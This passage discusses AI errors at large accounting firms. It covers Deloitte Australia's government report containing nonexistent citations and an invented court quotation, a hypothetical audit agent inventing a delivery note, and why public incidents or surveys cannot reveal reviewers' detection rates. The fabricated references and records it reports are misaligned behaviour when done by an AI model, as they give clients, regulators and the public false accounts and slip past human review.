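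The best-known AI failure at a large accounting firm happened in consulting, not auditing. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte Australia had agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee for a government report on the welfare system. The report cited academic papers that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI system, though the firm didn't say whether the system had caused the errors.

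Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, noticed the false references after the report had reached the client and the public. Any review inside Deloitte had failed to remove them. The case shows why citations need checking, but it provides little evidence about audit review, because consulting reports follow different rules and don't go through the same chain of reviewers.

The errors were also unusually easy for an outsider to find, because anyone could read the report and search for the papers it cited. But audit workpapers are confidential, so nobody outside the firm, its client and the regulators would normally see an agent's invented delivery note. The public might learn of the error only if the company later corrected its accounts, and even the correction might not reveal it.

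It is unclear whether any regulator has published an inspection finding or enforcement case about an AI agent's mistake in an audit. The absence of a well-known case would be weak reassurance, because large firms only recently began adding agents to their audit platforms and regulators generally inspect audits after the firm has signed them.

### Why public incidents can't give a detection rate

A detection rate compares the errors that checks caught with all the errors that agents made:

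detection rate = caught / (caught + missed)

Public incidents don't show how many errors reviewers catch or miss, because they exclude errors caught before anyone outside the firm saw them, as well as missed errors that nobody has discovered or disclosed.

The number of errors that become public is not enough to determine how often reviewers catch errors. Suppose four errors by audit agents become public, and we guess that one in ten missed errors does. Reviewers would then have missed about 40 errors. Their detection rate would be 90% if they had caught 360 others, but 20% if they had caught only 10.

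An increase in incidents is equally hard to interpret. It could mean that reviewers are missing more errors, that firms are using agents more often, or that journalists and regulators are looking harder.

Surveys of firms have a similar problem. If a quarter of respondents say that an AI error reached a board or an outsider, that doesn't mean a quarter of AI errors did. A company with one such error counts the same as a company with fifty, and respondents can report only the errors they know about.
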